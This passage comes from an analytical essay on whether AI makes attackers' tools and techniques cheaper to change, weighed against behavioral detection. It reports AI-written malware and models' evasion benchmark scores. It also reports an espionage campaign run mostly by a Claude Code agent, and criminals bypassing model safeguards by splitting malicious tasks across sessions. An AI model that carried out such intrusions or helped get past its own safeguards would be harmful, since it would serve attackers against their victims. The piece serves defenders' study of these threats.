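Check Point found the VoidLink malware framework before attackers had used it against anyone, according to the company's *VoidLink Signals the Start of a New Era in AI-Generated Malware*. By the time the framework was a week old, someone had submitted a compiled version to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, and Check Point's research began with that file. The developer had saved months of programming but lost the malware's secrecy almost immediately.

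Slopoly, by contrast, is a crude tool that worked in a real attack. IBM found this backdoor in early 2026 on a server belonging to a victim of Hive0163, a group that steals data and deploys ransomware. IBM thinks a model probably wrote it, and probably a less advanced one. Comments in the script describe it as "polymorphic", but it can't change its own code. IBM calls the script mediocre at best, yet the group used it to keep access to the server for more than a week. The group installed Slopoly late in the attack, when it already had several other backdoors in place, which suggests to IBM that it was testing the tool in a live attack. IBM says such malware now takes a fraction of the time to develop that it used to, but gives no figure.

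Practitioners disagree about how much effort AI saves attackers beyond simple scripts. In IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026), Anna Pham of Huntress says that AI writes scripts effectively, but that complex malware in languages such as Go and Rust still takes a lot of tuning by the attacker. IBM's Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp expects AI-generated malware to be mediocre only temporarily. VoidLink, which was planned in Zig, C and Go, had already gone beyond what Pham describes. However, its developer seems to have been skilled and gave the model unusually detailed specifications, so the tuning may have moved to the beginning of the project.

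Google has reported more cases than any other source here, but it gives no times or costs. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described productivity gains in malware development during the last quarter of 2025. Its May report covers an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that criminals probably found and weaponized with AI. It also covers PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Unlike ordinary malware, a tool like PROMPTSPY has the running cost of access to a working model. Google disabled the assets linked to PROMPTSPY's operators. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says similar malware exists but is "mostly experimental".

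Individual cases are weak evidence of how common such malware is. Unit 42 gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI, from AI-written ransomware to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename, and looked for them on its customers' computers. Only 12 had appeared there, and the company's products detected all 12. The largest group came from FunkSec, a ransomware family that researchers believe criminals wrote partly with AI. Seven FunkSec variants had compilation dates within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign of AI assistance, but the variants shared one codebase, and a developer without AI can also recompile a program once a day.

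The result is reassuring about early 2025 but less so about the present, because Unit 42's records end in June 2025, before VoidLink, Slopoly and the APT36 campaign. The samples also came from public repositories, published research and Palo Alto's own analysis reports, so they exclude malware that nobody had noticed or connected with AI. The amount of malware with an unrecognized link to AI may be large. Check Point Research notes in its 2026 annual report that AI's involvement is often invisible in the finished product, and VoidLink would have looked like the work of a well-funded team if its developer had been more careful.

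Arctic Wolf's 39 percent and Unit 42's perfect detection record can both be right because they cover different defenses. Arctic Wolf counted what signature-based antivirus found when it collected the samples, while Unit 42 counted what a whole set of defenses found, including behavioral analysis. If they are both right, a newly written tool often gets past signature-based antivirus but seldom gets past the full set of defenses. However, the two collections differ, and 12 samples are too few for a reliable detection rate.

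### How well models avoid security tools

To replace a tool, an attacker has to write a new one and get it to work without being caught. The AI security company Irregular tests evasion separately, as one of three areas covered by its "atomic" challenges, which are short tasks with a single objective. The other two areas are attacking simulated networks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* defines evasion as a model's ability to avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools.

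The scores are average success rates from Irregular's evaluations. The most recent are in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier ones are in Irregular's *Model Evaluation* (on GPT-5.2-Codex), OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

| Model | Network attacks | Vulnerabilities | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% |
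| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The models went from good to perfect in two of the areas and hardly improved at evasion. The two reports on GPT-5.6 Sol differ by five points on evasion, which is more than the total gain from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra. Irregular does not explain the difference, but it may have changed the tests or how it ran them, so small differences in evasion scores are not evidence that a model got better or worse.

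An average success rate of about 50 percent is compatible with another of Irregular's results, that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 of the medium and hard challenges at least once. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts at a task has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts. The average can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. Since it succeeded every time in the other two areas, both of the challenges it never solved must have been about evasion.

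OpenAI's own tests should be read with the same care. GPT-5.5 was the first of three models to pass a simulated intrusion in which the network locks out an agent that sets off too many defenses at once. A model passed if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, so a model that fails nine times out of ten would still have an 81 percent chance of passing.

Which of the two measures matters depends on whether the attacker can fail in private. An attacker who can rehearse privately needs only one success, and the failed attempts use up only some tokens. On the target's network, a single failure may expose the tool. If an intrusion involved three separate challenges of this kind and the model had a 52 percent chance at each, it would get through all three undetected only 14 percent of the time. Private rehearsal is easier against a widely sold antivirus product than against one organization's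 own monitoring, so the higher success rate probably applies to the antivirus product and the lower one to the organization's monitoring.

Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, so an ordinary customer should expect less help. Attackers can run GLM-5.2, an open model, without such safeguards. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places it in a similar range to GPT-5.2 but finds it less reliable, and reports no evasion score.

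The cost per success is falling, at least in the other tests. OpenAI reports that each success on Irregular's long attack scenarios cost less than half as much with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol was no cheaper than GPT-5.5, but GPT-6 Astra's successful runs against real systems cost substantially less than Sol's, assuming equal token prices. None of the reports gives a separate cost for evasion, which would be the most useful figure for estimating the cost of a replacement that works.

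### How far artifacts and tools have flattened

Artifacts are the hardest of these layers to judge. In Bianco's account, the attacker's main difficulty is working out which small peculiarity let defenders detect the tool. An attacker who can easily rewrite the entire program may remove the peculiarity without learning what it was.

Judging by APT36's malware, this works only in part. When the group moved from CrystalShell to ZigShell, the language changed but the format of the commands and of the messages announcing a new victim stayed nearly the same. Three of the group's Rust programs came from the same development environment, and two of them sent almost identical fixed values in their web requests. Bianco had this sort of artifact in mind, and these survived because they were carried over from the old programs or came from the same developer. An attacker could ask a model to change them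 too, but would first have to realize that they mattered. AI has probably made it easier to replace artifacts that come from how a program is built, and helped less with those that come from how its parts communicate, though nobody has measured either effect.

The evidence for flattening is much stronger at the tools layer. A tool's cost is nearly all labor, and both VoidLink and APT36's daily variants suggest that tools now require much less of it. The conclusion also holds under the previous section's invented prices. In the version where only $10 of a domain's $60 was labor, a tool cost 350 times as much as a domain. If AI makes labor 20 times cheaper, as VoidLink's plan suggests when read literally, the ratio falls to about 40. With the factor of 3.3 measured for penetration testing, it falls to about 133. If half of the AI-built tools also fail, while every human-built one worked, the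 ratio with the 3.3 factor rises to 266, still well below 350.

These figures include the price of a failed tool but not what defenders can learn when it fails. APT36 evidently took that risk seriously enough to keep its old frameworks running, and VoidLink became known before anyone had used it. A new tool also helps only against defenders who were looking for the old one. Unit 42 found that AI had changed how malware was written but not how it ran, so existing behavioral detection caught it. Attackers can now replace their tools far more cheaply, but doing so helps them less where defenders watch for techniques that stay the same when the tools change.

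## Why techniques are harder to change than tools

When defenders watch for techniques, an attacker has to change behavior as well as tools, and the effort required varies greatly. Attackers can carry out most techniques in several ways, and may need only minutes to switch from one way to another. Giving up a technique is harder, because the attacker then needs a different one that achieves the same goal, and only some will work on the target's systems.

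### Details, implementations and techniques

ATT&CK divides many techniques into sub-techniques, but the next level down is one attacker's specific procedure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) adds a level in between, the "implementation", which is a way of carrying out a technique that differs from others in what it does to the system, not only in names or settings. Feffer, who leads detection engineering at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives the example of scheduled tasks. This Windows feature runs a program at a chosen time, and intruders use it to keep their malware running. The same task can be created in several ways that leave different traces: with PowerShell, with the command-line program schtasks.exe, from a file that describes the task, or through the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

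| What the attacker changes | Example | What the change takes |
|---|---|---|
| A detail | The name of the task | Almost nothing |
| The implementation | PowerShell to schtasks.exe | Writing and testing a new script |
| The technique | Scheduled tasks to some other way of restarting a program | A route that the target's systems allow, and learning to use it |

AI helps attackers most when they change how they implement a technique, because models write scripts well. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule written for a PowerShell procedure, which fails once the attacker reaches the same goal through a different interpreter. The paper also says that generative AI has made new scripts and commands easier to produce, but it doesn't measure by how much.

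Changing techniques can be hard whatever labor's share of the cost, because the attacker needs another technique that achieves the same goal. The earlier cost formula assumes that one exists. That holds for an attacker who can no longer schedule tasks, because Windows has other ways to restart a program. But some goals have few substitutes or none. Where there are none, cheaper labor can only make it cheaper to search for a method nobody has noticed yet, and the search may find nothing.

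The number of techniques under an ATT&CK tactic overstates how many real alternatives an attacker has. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues built a system called ARMS that takes a detection rule and looks for techniques an attacker might use instead. It picks techniques that are neighbors in ATT&CK's hierarchy, have similar descriptions, or need the same conditions and serve the same tactic. A language model then discards those that the organization's systems rule out, such as Mac-only techniques on a Windows network. In one example, ARMS starts from a technique for listing user accounts and suggests techniques for listing running programs and permission groups. All three serve the tactic ATT&CK calls discovery, but an intruder who needs a full list of accounts won't get one from a list of running programs.

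### Finding what the attacker cannot avoid

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense released Summiting the Pyramid in 2023 to help defenders write behavioral rules that keep working when attackers change details and implementations. Summiting the Pyramid scores whatever a rule looks for from 1 to 5. Level 1 is for values the attacker can change at will, level 2 for features of a tool the attacker brings, and level 3 for features of a tool that was already there. Level 4 is for things common to some implementations of a technique but not all, and level 5 is for things nobody can avoid when using the technique. A letter shows where the data come from, such as K for the kernel, the core of the operating system, or A for an application. Attackers find it harder to avoid being recorded in the kernel than in an application. Like Bianco's layers, the levels are a ranking and don't give amounts of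 time or money.

Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, describe three steps for writing a rule:

1. Find the spanning sets, which are sets of observable events that appear however someone carries out the technique.
2. Choose the spanning set that is most specific to malicious activity, putting resistance to evasion first and accuracy second.
3. Add exclusions for known harmless activity, based on values that an attacker would find hard to imitate.

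The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection* applies these steps to scheduled tasks. The first step identifies two registry keys where Windows records every new task, however it is created. A rule based on these keys scores 5K. Windows also logs event 4698 when someone creates a task through PowerShell, schtasks.exe or the graphical Task Scheduler. A rule based on that event scores 4A because it misses at least one other way to create a task.

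In the second step, the registry keys prove too noisy. They don't distinguish an intruder's task from an administrator's, and a rule based on them would also fire for any other key created in the same part of the registry. The guide therefore uses event 4698, which has fewer false alarms and includes the content of the task. One implementation doesn't trigger event 4698, so the event alone is not a spanning set by the Center's definition. Even in its worked example, the guide gives up some resistance to evasion for a usable rule.

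The third step is to exclude harmless tasks, and the guide compares recognizing them by name with recognizing them by the command they run. Windows ignores the name when it runs a task, so an attacker can choose any name on the approved list. The command is harder to fake because it determines which program starts. The guide excludes one command, which launches an Adobe program from a folder that an attacker can't modify without elevated permissions.

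The finished rule still scores 4A. An attacker can't evade it by renaming the task or by switching between PowerShell, schtasks.exe and the graphical program. The attacker has to use an implementation that event 4698 misses, obtain elevated permissions to exploit the exclusion, or give up scheduled tasks. The rule will also fire for harmless tasks that aren't on the list yet, such as Microsoft Office updates. The Center gives no count of false positives before or after the exclusion, and says results will vary between networks.

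Parts of an attacker's network traffic can also stay the same when the tool changes. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Example Mappings* examines two programs, one command-line and one graphical, that schedule tasks on another computer. Both contact the same interface on the remote machine. An attacker could have AI write a third program in an afternoon, but if it uses the same Windows service, it will have to contact that interface as well.

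### Fixed points in phishing

Push Security gives similar examples from phishing, such as device code phishing, which abuses a sign-in method for televisions, printers and other devices that are awkward to type on. Normally, the device shows a short code, which its owner enters on a computer. In the attack, the attacker starts the sign-in and tricks the victim into entering the code. Push Security points out that a phishing kit can change its infrastructure daily but always has to request the code from the same kind of address, the device authorization endpoint. For a Microsoft account, Microsoft runs that endpoint, so the attacker can't move it.

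Defenders can use this without recognizing any kit. They can turn off device code sign-in altogether, although Virtualization Review warns that some legitimate uses might break and need exceptions. They can also warn anyone who opens a page for entering device codes. Green (2026) says in *ConsentFix v3* that Push Security's product can do this for any application that supports such codes, and so protects against kits nobody has identified yet.

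ClickFix has a weaker fixed point, the clipboard. The victim sees what looks like a test to prove they are human, with instructions to copy text and paste it into a Windows command box. The text is a command that runs the attacker's code. According to Push Security, which sells a feature that blocks malicious copying in the browser, ClickFix always manipulates the clipboard. This fixed point is weaker because copying is part of a trick that attackers design, whereas the device authorization endpoint is part of the system they are attacking.

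In a ConsentFix attack, the victim signs in on a genuine Microsoft page and then gives the attacker the resulting web address, which contains a code that gives access to the account. Green (2026), in *ConsentFix debrief*, traces the attack to an earlier campaign in which victims sent the address back by email. In the version that Push Security found, victims pasted it into a web page. Within days, the security researcher John Hammond had demonstrated a smoother version in which they dragged and dropped it. A rule that looked for pasting would have matched only one of these three versions, but in all of them Microsoft has to issue the code and the attacker has to redeem it. Green therefore suggests checking whether a sign-in from one IP address leads to activity from another, although the attacker can influence which IP addresses appear.

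Even a fixed point that the attacker can't influence covers only one technique. Turning off device code sign-in doesn't stop ConsentFix, which uses a different sign-in procedure. Green describes the two as different front doors into the same system, and both give an attacker essentially the same access. An attacker who can no longer use device code sign-in can switch to ConsentFix with little effort, now that someone has found it and criminals have a toolkit for it.

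But such doors are limited in number, and defenders can close some of them. The researchers Fabian Bader and Dirk-jan Mollema found 11 Microsoft applications that are vulnerable to ConsentFix and exempt from some access rules. An organization can restrict each application to the staff who need it, which leaves fewer people for an attacker to trick. AI could help both attackers and defenders find more doors faster. Green considers human creativity necessary for this search, but it may not be for much longer, since criminals probably used AI to find the previously unknown software flaw that Google reported in May. Exploiting a new flaw is usually a new instance of an old technique, but searching for one is similar to searching for a new door.

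### Behavioral rules that match only one procedure

All this assumes that defenders have rules that detect techniques, but many rules named after a technique detect only one way of typing a command. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) studied 292 rules that detect suspicious programs starting on Windows. The rules came from the February 4, 2021 version of Sigma, a large public collection that many organizations use. For each rule, the researchers tried to perform exactly the same action as a command it detects, without triggering that rule or any other Sigma rule that the original command had not triggered.

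| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evasion | 110 | 38% |
| Partial evasion | 19 | 7% |
| Evasion possible but unconfirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Rule did not work in the first place | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

The researchers changed only how a command was written, which is an even smaller change than a new implementation and closer to altering a file to get a new hash. The rules that failed were artifact rules in the pyramid's terms, even though they described behavior. The study covers one type of rule, which made up 41 percent of the collection at the time, and maintainers have revised many Sigma rules since. But Uetz and colleagues argue that the problem is inherent in this kind of rule, because nobody can write down every variation of a command.

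They also built a system that compares new activity with both the rules and the organization's normal activity. It caught 70 percent of their 512 handmade evasions and raised no false alerts on four weeks of data from a network with more than 50,000 users. So even when attackers can easily evade a rule, they often still do something similar to what it describes.

People who write detections have complained about such rules for years. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) argues for testing a rule against more than one tool, because a rule that catches one tool but misses another with the same function is specific to the first tool. CrowdStrike, a security company that takes part in Summiting the Pyramid, describes many rules labeled with ATT&CK techniques as brittle. The labels hide this problem because security teams often show their coverage as a chart of ATT&CK in which a technique turns green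 once they have a rule for it. Feffer proposes counting implementations instead. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, its coverage is 2/8, but the chart would still be green. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 Sigma rules and concluded that their ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is.

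These findings weaken the usual advice about behavioral detection, but they don't show that AI has erased the differences between the pyramid's layers. Uetz and colleagues wrote their evasions by hand against rules from 2021, so these rules were easy to evade before anyone had capable AI. If an AI agent gets past such a rule today, it has changed a procedure, but changing the technique could be as hard as ever. Testing the top layer would require rules that cover every known implementation of a technique.

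Such coverage is easier to achieve than it sounds, because there are far fewer ways to implement a technique than to write a command. Feffer's team used a language model to compile a catalog of implementations from ATT&CK and a public library of scripted test attacks. ARMS uses the same library to write new rules for substitute techniques, and about 92 percent of its new rules detected the original behavior despite variations in technique. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues exclude entirely new techniques and custom tools that don't match any documented behavior, so their system can help defenders catch up with known attacks but can't anticipate undocumented ones.

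### Robust rules and ordinary administration

Defenders can write rules that cover every implementation of a technique, but those rules usually flag legitimate activity too. For example, administrators also schedule tasks, so a rule that detects every way an intruder could schedule one will usually flag administrators as well.

Security teams can receive a huge number of harmless alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations center, the team that handles an organization's alerts, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent were about true attacks, while 49 percent correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. At those rates, the team would have to find between two and 13 alerts about true attacks each day among 12,000 to 66,000 that were accurate but harmless. AI may be able to sort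 through them, but without such help, a rule that produces more harmless alerts can leave the team worse off.

The usual remedy is an exclusion, and few are as careful as the one in the Center's guide. Dhananjeyan and U analyzed 8,234 changes to the logic of Sigma rules over nine years. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for every removal. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. The researchers suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents those alerts.

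They also looked at exclusions based on a file's location or name. A program without special permissions could satisfy 64.1 percent of these, while 33 percent required permission to write to a protected folder. An attacker can evade a rule either by avoiding what it looks for or by fitting one of its exclusions, so the rule is only as hard to evade as the easier of the two. A rule based on a level 5 observable can therefore be as easy to evade as a level 1 rule if one of its exclusions depends on a filename.

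The figures cover a public collection of rules. Organizations also add private exclusions, which attackers can't simply look up and which the Center advises keeping secret. But anyone who adopts Sigma's rules unchanged also adopts its exclusions, including those for software they have never used. Maintainers also don't seem to review the most important exclusions sooner. When a rule was the collection's only one for a technique, its exclusions lasted just as long as those on other rules.

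Exclusions are only part of the upkeep. In 2013, Bianco argued that defenders who have learned to detect behavior can add each new detection with little extra work. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced what happened to 6,859 rules after they were added to Sigma and to a collection run by the software company Splunk. Maintainers had changed the logic of about 56 percent of them. Roughly a quarter to a third of rules went back and forth between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms, without settling. Still, the typical rule that changed did so only twice, so the public versions don't need constant work. The figures leave out the work each organization has to do to fit the rules to its own network.

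### Living off the land

Some attackers live off the land, which means they attack with legitimate programs or services that the target already uses or trusts. They don't need to evade anything, because what they do is normal on the target's network. Defenders can see this activity and still not know whether it is an attack. The intrusion that Huntress investigated in June 2026 was largely of this kind, apart from its AI-written script.

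A spanning set doesn't solve this, because it appears in both harmless and malicious uses. In 2024, Adams and colleagues left living off the land for future work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since introduced the term "ambiguous technique" for one whose observable traces aren't enough to determine intent. Its *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* recommends judging such a technique by its context and by the other techniques that occur with it. For example, creating a scheduled task may be harmless, but it is more suspicious if the account has just signed in from an unfamiliar address and started reading stored passwords.

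Combining signals reduces false positives, but by less than it would if the signals were independent. If three independent signals each appear on 1 percent of harmless machines a day, all three appear together on one machine in a million. But an administrator setting up a new server may well trigger all three within an hour. A rule that requires every signal is also easier to evade. An attacker with a 20 percent chance of avoiding each of the three has a 49 percent chance of avoiding at least one, which is enough to defeat the rule.

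Nobody seems to have measured how well this method works on real networks. Cunningham (2026), writing for the Center, asks defenders to try it on one or two ambiguous techniques and report how it affects false positives, analysts' workload and missed attacks.

Living off the land is therefore a more serious objection to behavioral detection than brittle rules are. Defenders can rewrite a brittle rule, but they may have no practical way to block an ambiguous technique, and an attacker who isn't blocked doesn't need to replace it. The top of the pyramid then poses little difficulty for the attacker, with or without AI. Defenders can still remove the opportunity by uninstalling a program nobody needs or turning off a sign-in method nobody uses. An attacker who lives off the land depends on what the target leaves available, and AI can't restore a feature the target has turned off.

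### How quickly a new technique spreads

Attackers can use techniques that others invented. The best-known evidence that they are adopting them faster is that ConsentFix moved from a Russian state group to criminals in six weeks, compared with about a year for device code phishing and ClickFix, though this comparison is weaker than it looks.

Push Security (2025) announced ConsentFix on December 11, 2025, and Green dates the criminal toolkit to January 2026. So the six weeks run from the announcement to the first toolkit, not from the state group's first use, and the manual version by email was older still. In April, 19 weeks after the announcement, Green still described the toolkit as new and closer to a proof of concept than to an industrial service. He said ConsentFix could be about to go mainstream.

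By Green's dates, researchers had known about device code phishing since 2021, state groups adopted it in 2024, and criminals took it up widely only in 2026. The technique therefore took about two years to go from state use to widespread criminal use, which ConsentFix had not reached by April. Techniques may well be spreading faster, but this comparison is between the first toolkit for ConsentFix and the widespread use of device code phishing.

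Once criminals have good kits, use of a technique can grow rapidly. Push Security's detections of device code phishing rose 37.5-fold in the first months of 2026, though growth in the company's customer base could explain some of that. Attackers using one kit, EvilTokens, hit more than 340 organizations in five countries in March. Tycoon 2FA, the most common kit of its type in Push Security's data, has also added device code phishing, so its customers can change technique without learning much or writing any code.

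For those customers, the pyramid's order can reverse. In the earlier invented example, a new technique cost $60,000 before AI and a new tool cost $21,000. If a kit developer pays the $60,000 and shares the cost among 200 customers, each pays $300, far less than each would spend to develop a tool. This would hold without AI, but AI makes it even cheaper to turn a known technique into a product. However, all 200 customers then rely on the same technique. If defenders learn to detect what every version of it has in common, the customers all lose it at once and need someone to sell them another.

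## What AI-assisted attackers and AI agents have done

EvilTokens' customers pay a developer for a technique, but an attacker with access to a capable model can ask it for help with any step of an intrusion. If AI has made behavior as easy to change as files and domains, we would expect attackers to be using it to vary what they do inside a victim's network, as well as to write malware.

### What attackers ask models to do

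*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized what each account had done, identified the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

| What attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts |
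|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Obfuscating files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Impairing defenses | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Of the 832 accounts, 560 involved malware development and only 54 involved lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Most attackers therefore wanted help with tools and disguising them, which is also where AI seems to save the most labor. This fits the view that AI flattens the pyramid up to the tools layer but not much further.

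But the gap between 560 and 54 doesn't mean that AI saves ten times as much on malware as on lateral movement. Attackers already have ready-made programs for moving through a network and may not need AI's help. Many of the accounts may have belonged to people who never got into a network. Models from 2025 may also have been poor at lateral movement, in which case the gap could close as they improve.

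There are signs that attackers are shifting toward work inside networks. Between the first and second half of the year, the use of Claude to find out which user accounts exist on a compromised system, known as account discovery, rose by 8.9 percent, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent. Its use for developing capabilities, a category that includes malware, fell by 12 percent, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. These changes are small, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half.

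The researchers' risk scores changed much more. Each account's score, from 0 to 100, adds up assessments of the attacker, how much the model helped, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 to 56.1 percent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection by Anthropic may have contributed to the rise. Even so, attackers seem to have become more dangerous while using much the same mix of techniques, which helps defenders who already watch for those techniques.

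An account's number of techniques correlated only weakly with its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, which explains about 7 percent of the variation in risk scores. This is partly because of how the researchers defined risk, since an attacker who gets a lot of help with a few techniques can score highly.

Attackers' skill also made little difference to how many techniques they used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues comment that five years ago, 16 techniques might have suggested a mature and well-funded operation.

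This is the study's best support for the flattening argument. Bianco put TTPs at the top of the pyramid because attackers have to learn new behaviors, and a beginner using a model may need to learn much less. However, the study has no comparable group of beginners from before AI, and an attacker who asks for help with a technique may not have carried it out.

Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 observations to existing ATT&CK categories. Rules that detect those techniques should therefore work against AI-assisted attackers too. But researchers who sort activity into a fixed catalog could easily overlook a technique that isn't in it.

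The study covers only accounts that one company caught misusing its models, and only those with enough detail to analyze. It probably underrepresents careful attackers, and also the later stages of an attack if some attackers write their malware with Claude and then use another model, or none, inside the network.

The main limitation for the pyramid is that the researchers counted the techniques attackers used, not the techniques they changed after a defender blocked them. An attacker whose 16 techniques all work has no reason to learn another. The figures can show that AI helps people adopt known techniques, but not how hard it is for them to give one up and replace it.

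Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, analyzed chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online, including prompts to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers of all skill levels were using AI models, most of them closed, to develop attacks and look for exploitable weaknesses in software.

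Talos's sample has a different bias from Anthropic's. It includes attackers whom AI companies may not have caught, but only those careless enough to leave their logs exposed. The logs record what attackers asked for but not how defenders responded, so, like Anthropic's data, they don't show what happens after a defender blocks a technique.

Talos concluded that the models' safeguards "did not provide much protection", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. If so, many criminals get help from commercial models at close to the ordinary price. The logs predate the latest models, whose developers have added stricter controls on cybersecurity requests.

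### GTG-1002

The state-sponsored attacker that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 stands out in the company's data for how it used AI. It was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Guru and colleagues write that it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and they gave it the maximum risk score of 100.

The attacker's techniques were not unusual, and included logging in to other machines remotely and packing up stolen files. The attacker used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. That is almost twice the median number of techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable number, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

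The campaign stood out because an AI agent carried out most of it. The attacker connected Claude Code to open-source penetration testing tools, and the agent ran commands, exploited weaknesses, stole credentials and decided what to do next. People stepped in only at a few key points. APT36's operators, by contrast, had AI write their malware but typed their commands by hand.

GTG-1002 therefore saved labor without changing the indicators at the top of the pyramid. A rule that covered every implementation of one of GTG-1002's 30 techniques should have worked whether a person or an agent typed the command. The agent might have tried something else once the rule stopped it, but Anthropic's account of the campaign doesn't include a case of this.

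Less capable attackers can now get automation like GTG-1002's without building it themselves. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes ARTEX, an open-source framework in which several agents carry out an attack together. Its developers released it in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August.

Agents can also save attackers a lot of time. Palo Alto Networks said in September that it had responded to an intrusion in which a human attacker used a frontier model to breach a company's network autonomously in under ten hours. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports Palo Alto Networks' estimate that several human attackers would have needed around two weeks. These figures imply a much larger saving than the factor of about 3 that researchers measured for penetration testing, though they compare a real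 intrusion with a hypothetical one.

### Faster intrusions with familiar methods

The security company ReliaQuest reached a similar conclusion from its customers' incidents in a June 2026 report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, the company found that AI makes attacks cheaper, faster and easier to customize but doesn't fundamentally change how intrusions work. ReliaQuest found signs that attackers had used AI to generate phishing pages, write tools for keeping access and stealing passwords, and pad their code to make it harder to analyze. Attackers also disguised malware as popular AI products, which doesn't require them to use AI.

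In one of ReliaQuest's examples, attackers deployed AI-assisted web shells, small programs that give them control of a web server, in 60 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* cites an earlier ReliaQuest report, which found that attackers in 2025 took an average of 34 minutes to get from their first access to lateral movement, and that the fastest took four minutes. The average was 29 percent lower than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

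It is unclear how much of this speed is due to AI. ReliaQuest attributes it to AI and automation together, and says that 80 percent of ransomware groups use one or both. An ordinary script can also move from one machine to the next in four minutes. CrowdStrike, a ReliaQuest competitor, counted 89 percent more attacks by AI-using attackers in 2025 and found that AI had shortened the time between deciding on an attack and carrying it out, according to ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*.

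Attackers can also use familiar methods to reach many more victims. The EvilTokens platform used device code phishing, a technique that was about five years old. It hit more than 340 organizations in March and had affected 10,000 in 120 countries by the time Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September. According to The Straits Times, AI enabled criminals with limited programming knowledge to build the platform.

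Attackers may keep a technique because it is hard to replace or because nobody has made them replace it. Supporters of behavioral detection can cite all of this as evidence that techniques are durable, but unchanged methods alone are not enough to show that. The old methods still work against the many organizations that have brittle rules or respond slowly, so attackers might have carried on just as ReliaQuest describes even if AI had made new techniques almost effortless.

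Speed is a more immediate problem for defenders than variety. Even if a rule detects an intruder's first access, an analyst may not read the alert for an hour. At the average speed in ReliaQuest's data, the intruder would by then have been on a second machine for 26 minutes.

### Order and timing as an indicator

If an agent runs through ordinary techniques unusually fast, defenders could look for the sequence. ReliaQuest recommends tracking the volume and timing patterns of AI-assisted campaigns. Anthropic says the software that attackers build around a model to let it chain the stages of an attack together is a "more durable differentiator" of high-risk attackers than their techniques.

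Anthropic can see an attacker's prompts and how the agent is set up. A defender sees only what reaches the network, such as sign-ins, commands and file transfers, and has to infer that an agent is behind them. The details an AI company uses to distinguish attackers may therefore be of little use to its customers' security teams.

The order of an attacker's actions is partly fixed. An attacker has to steal a password before using it, and reach a second machine before taking files from it. AI can't remove these dependencies, so they resemble the fixed points in phishing. But administrators' work has dependencies too, and attackers can choose the order of many other steps.

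Timing is easier to change. Suppose a rule raises an alert when one account lists the other users, signs in to three unfamiliar machines and packs up a folder of files, all within ten minutes. The attacker can evade it by having the agent wait a day between steps, which takes almost no labor. The defender could extend the rule's window to a week, but many administrators will do the same three things in that time for ordinary reasons.

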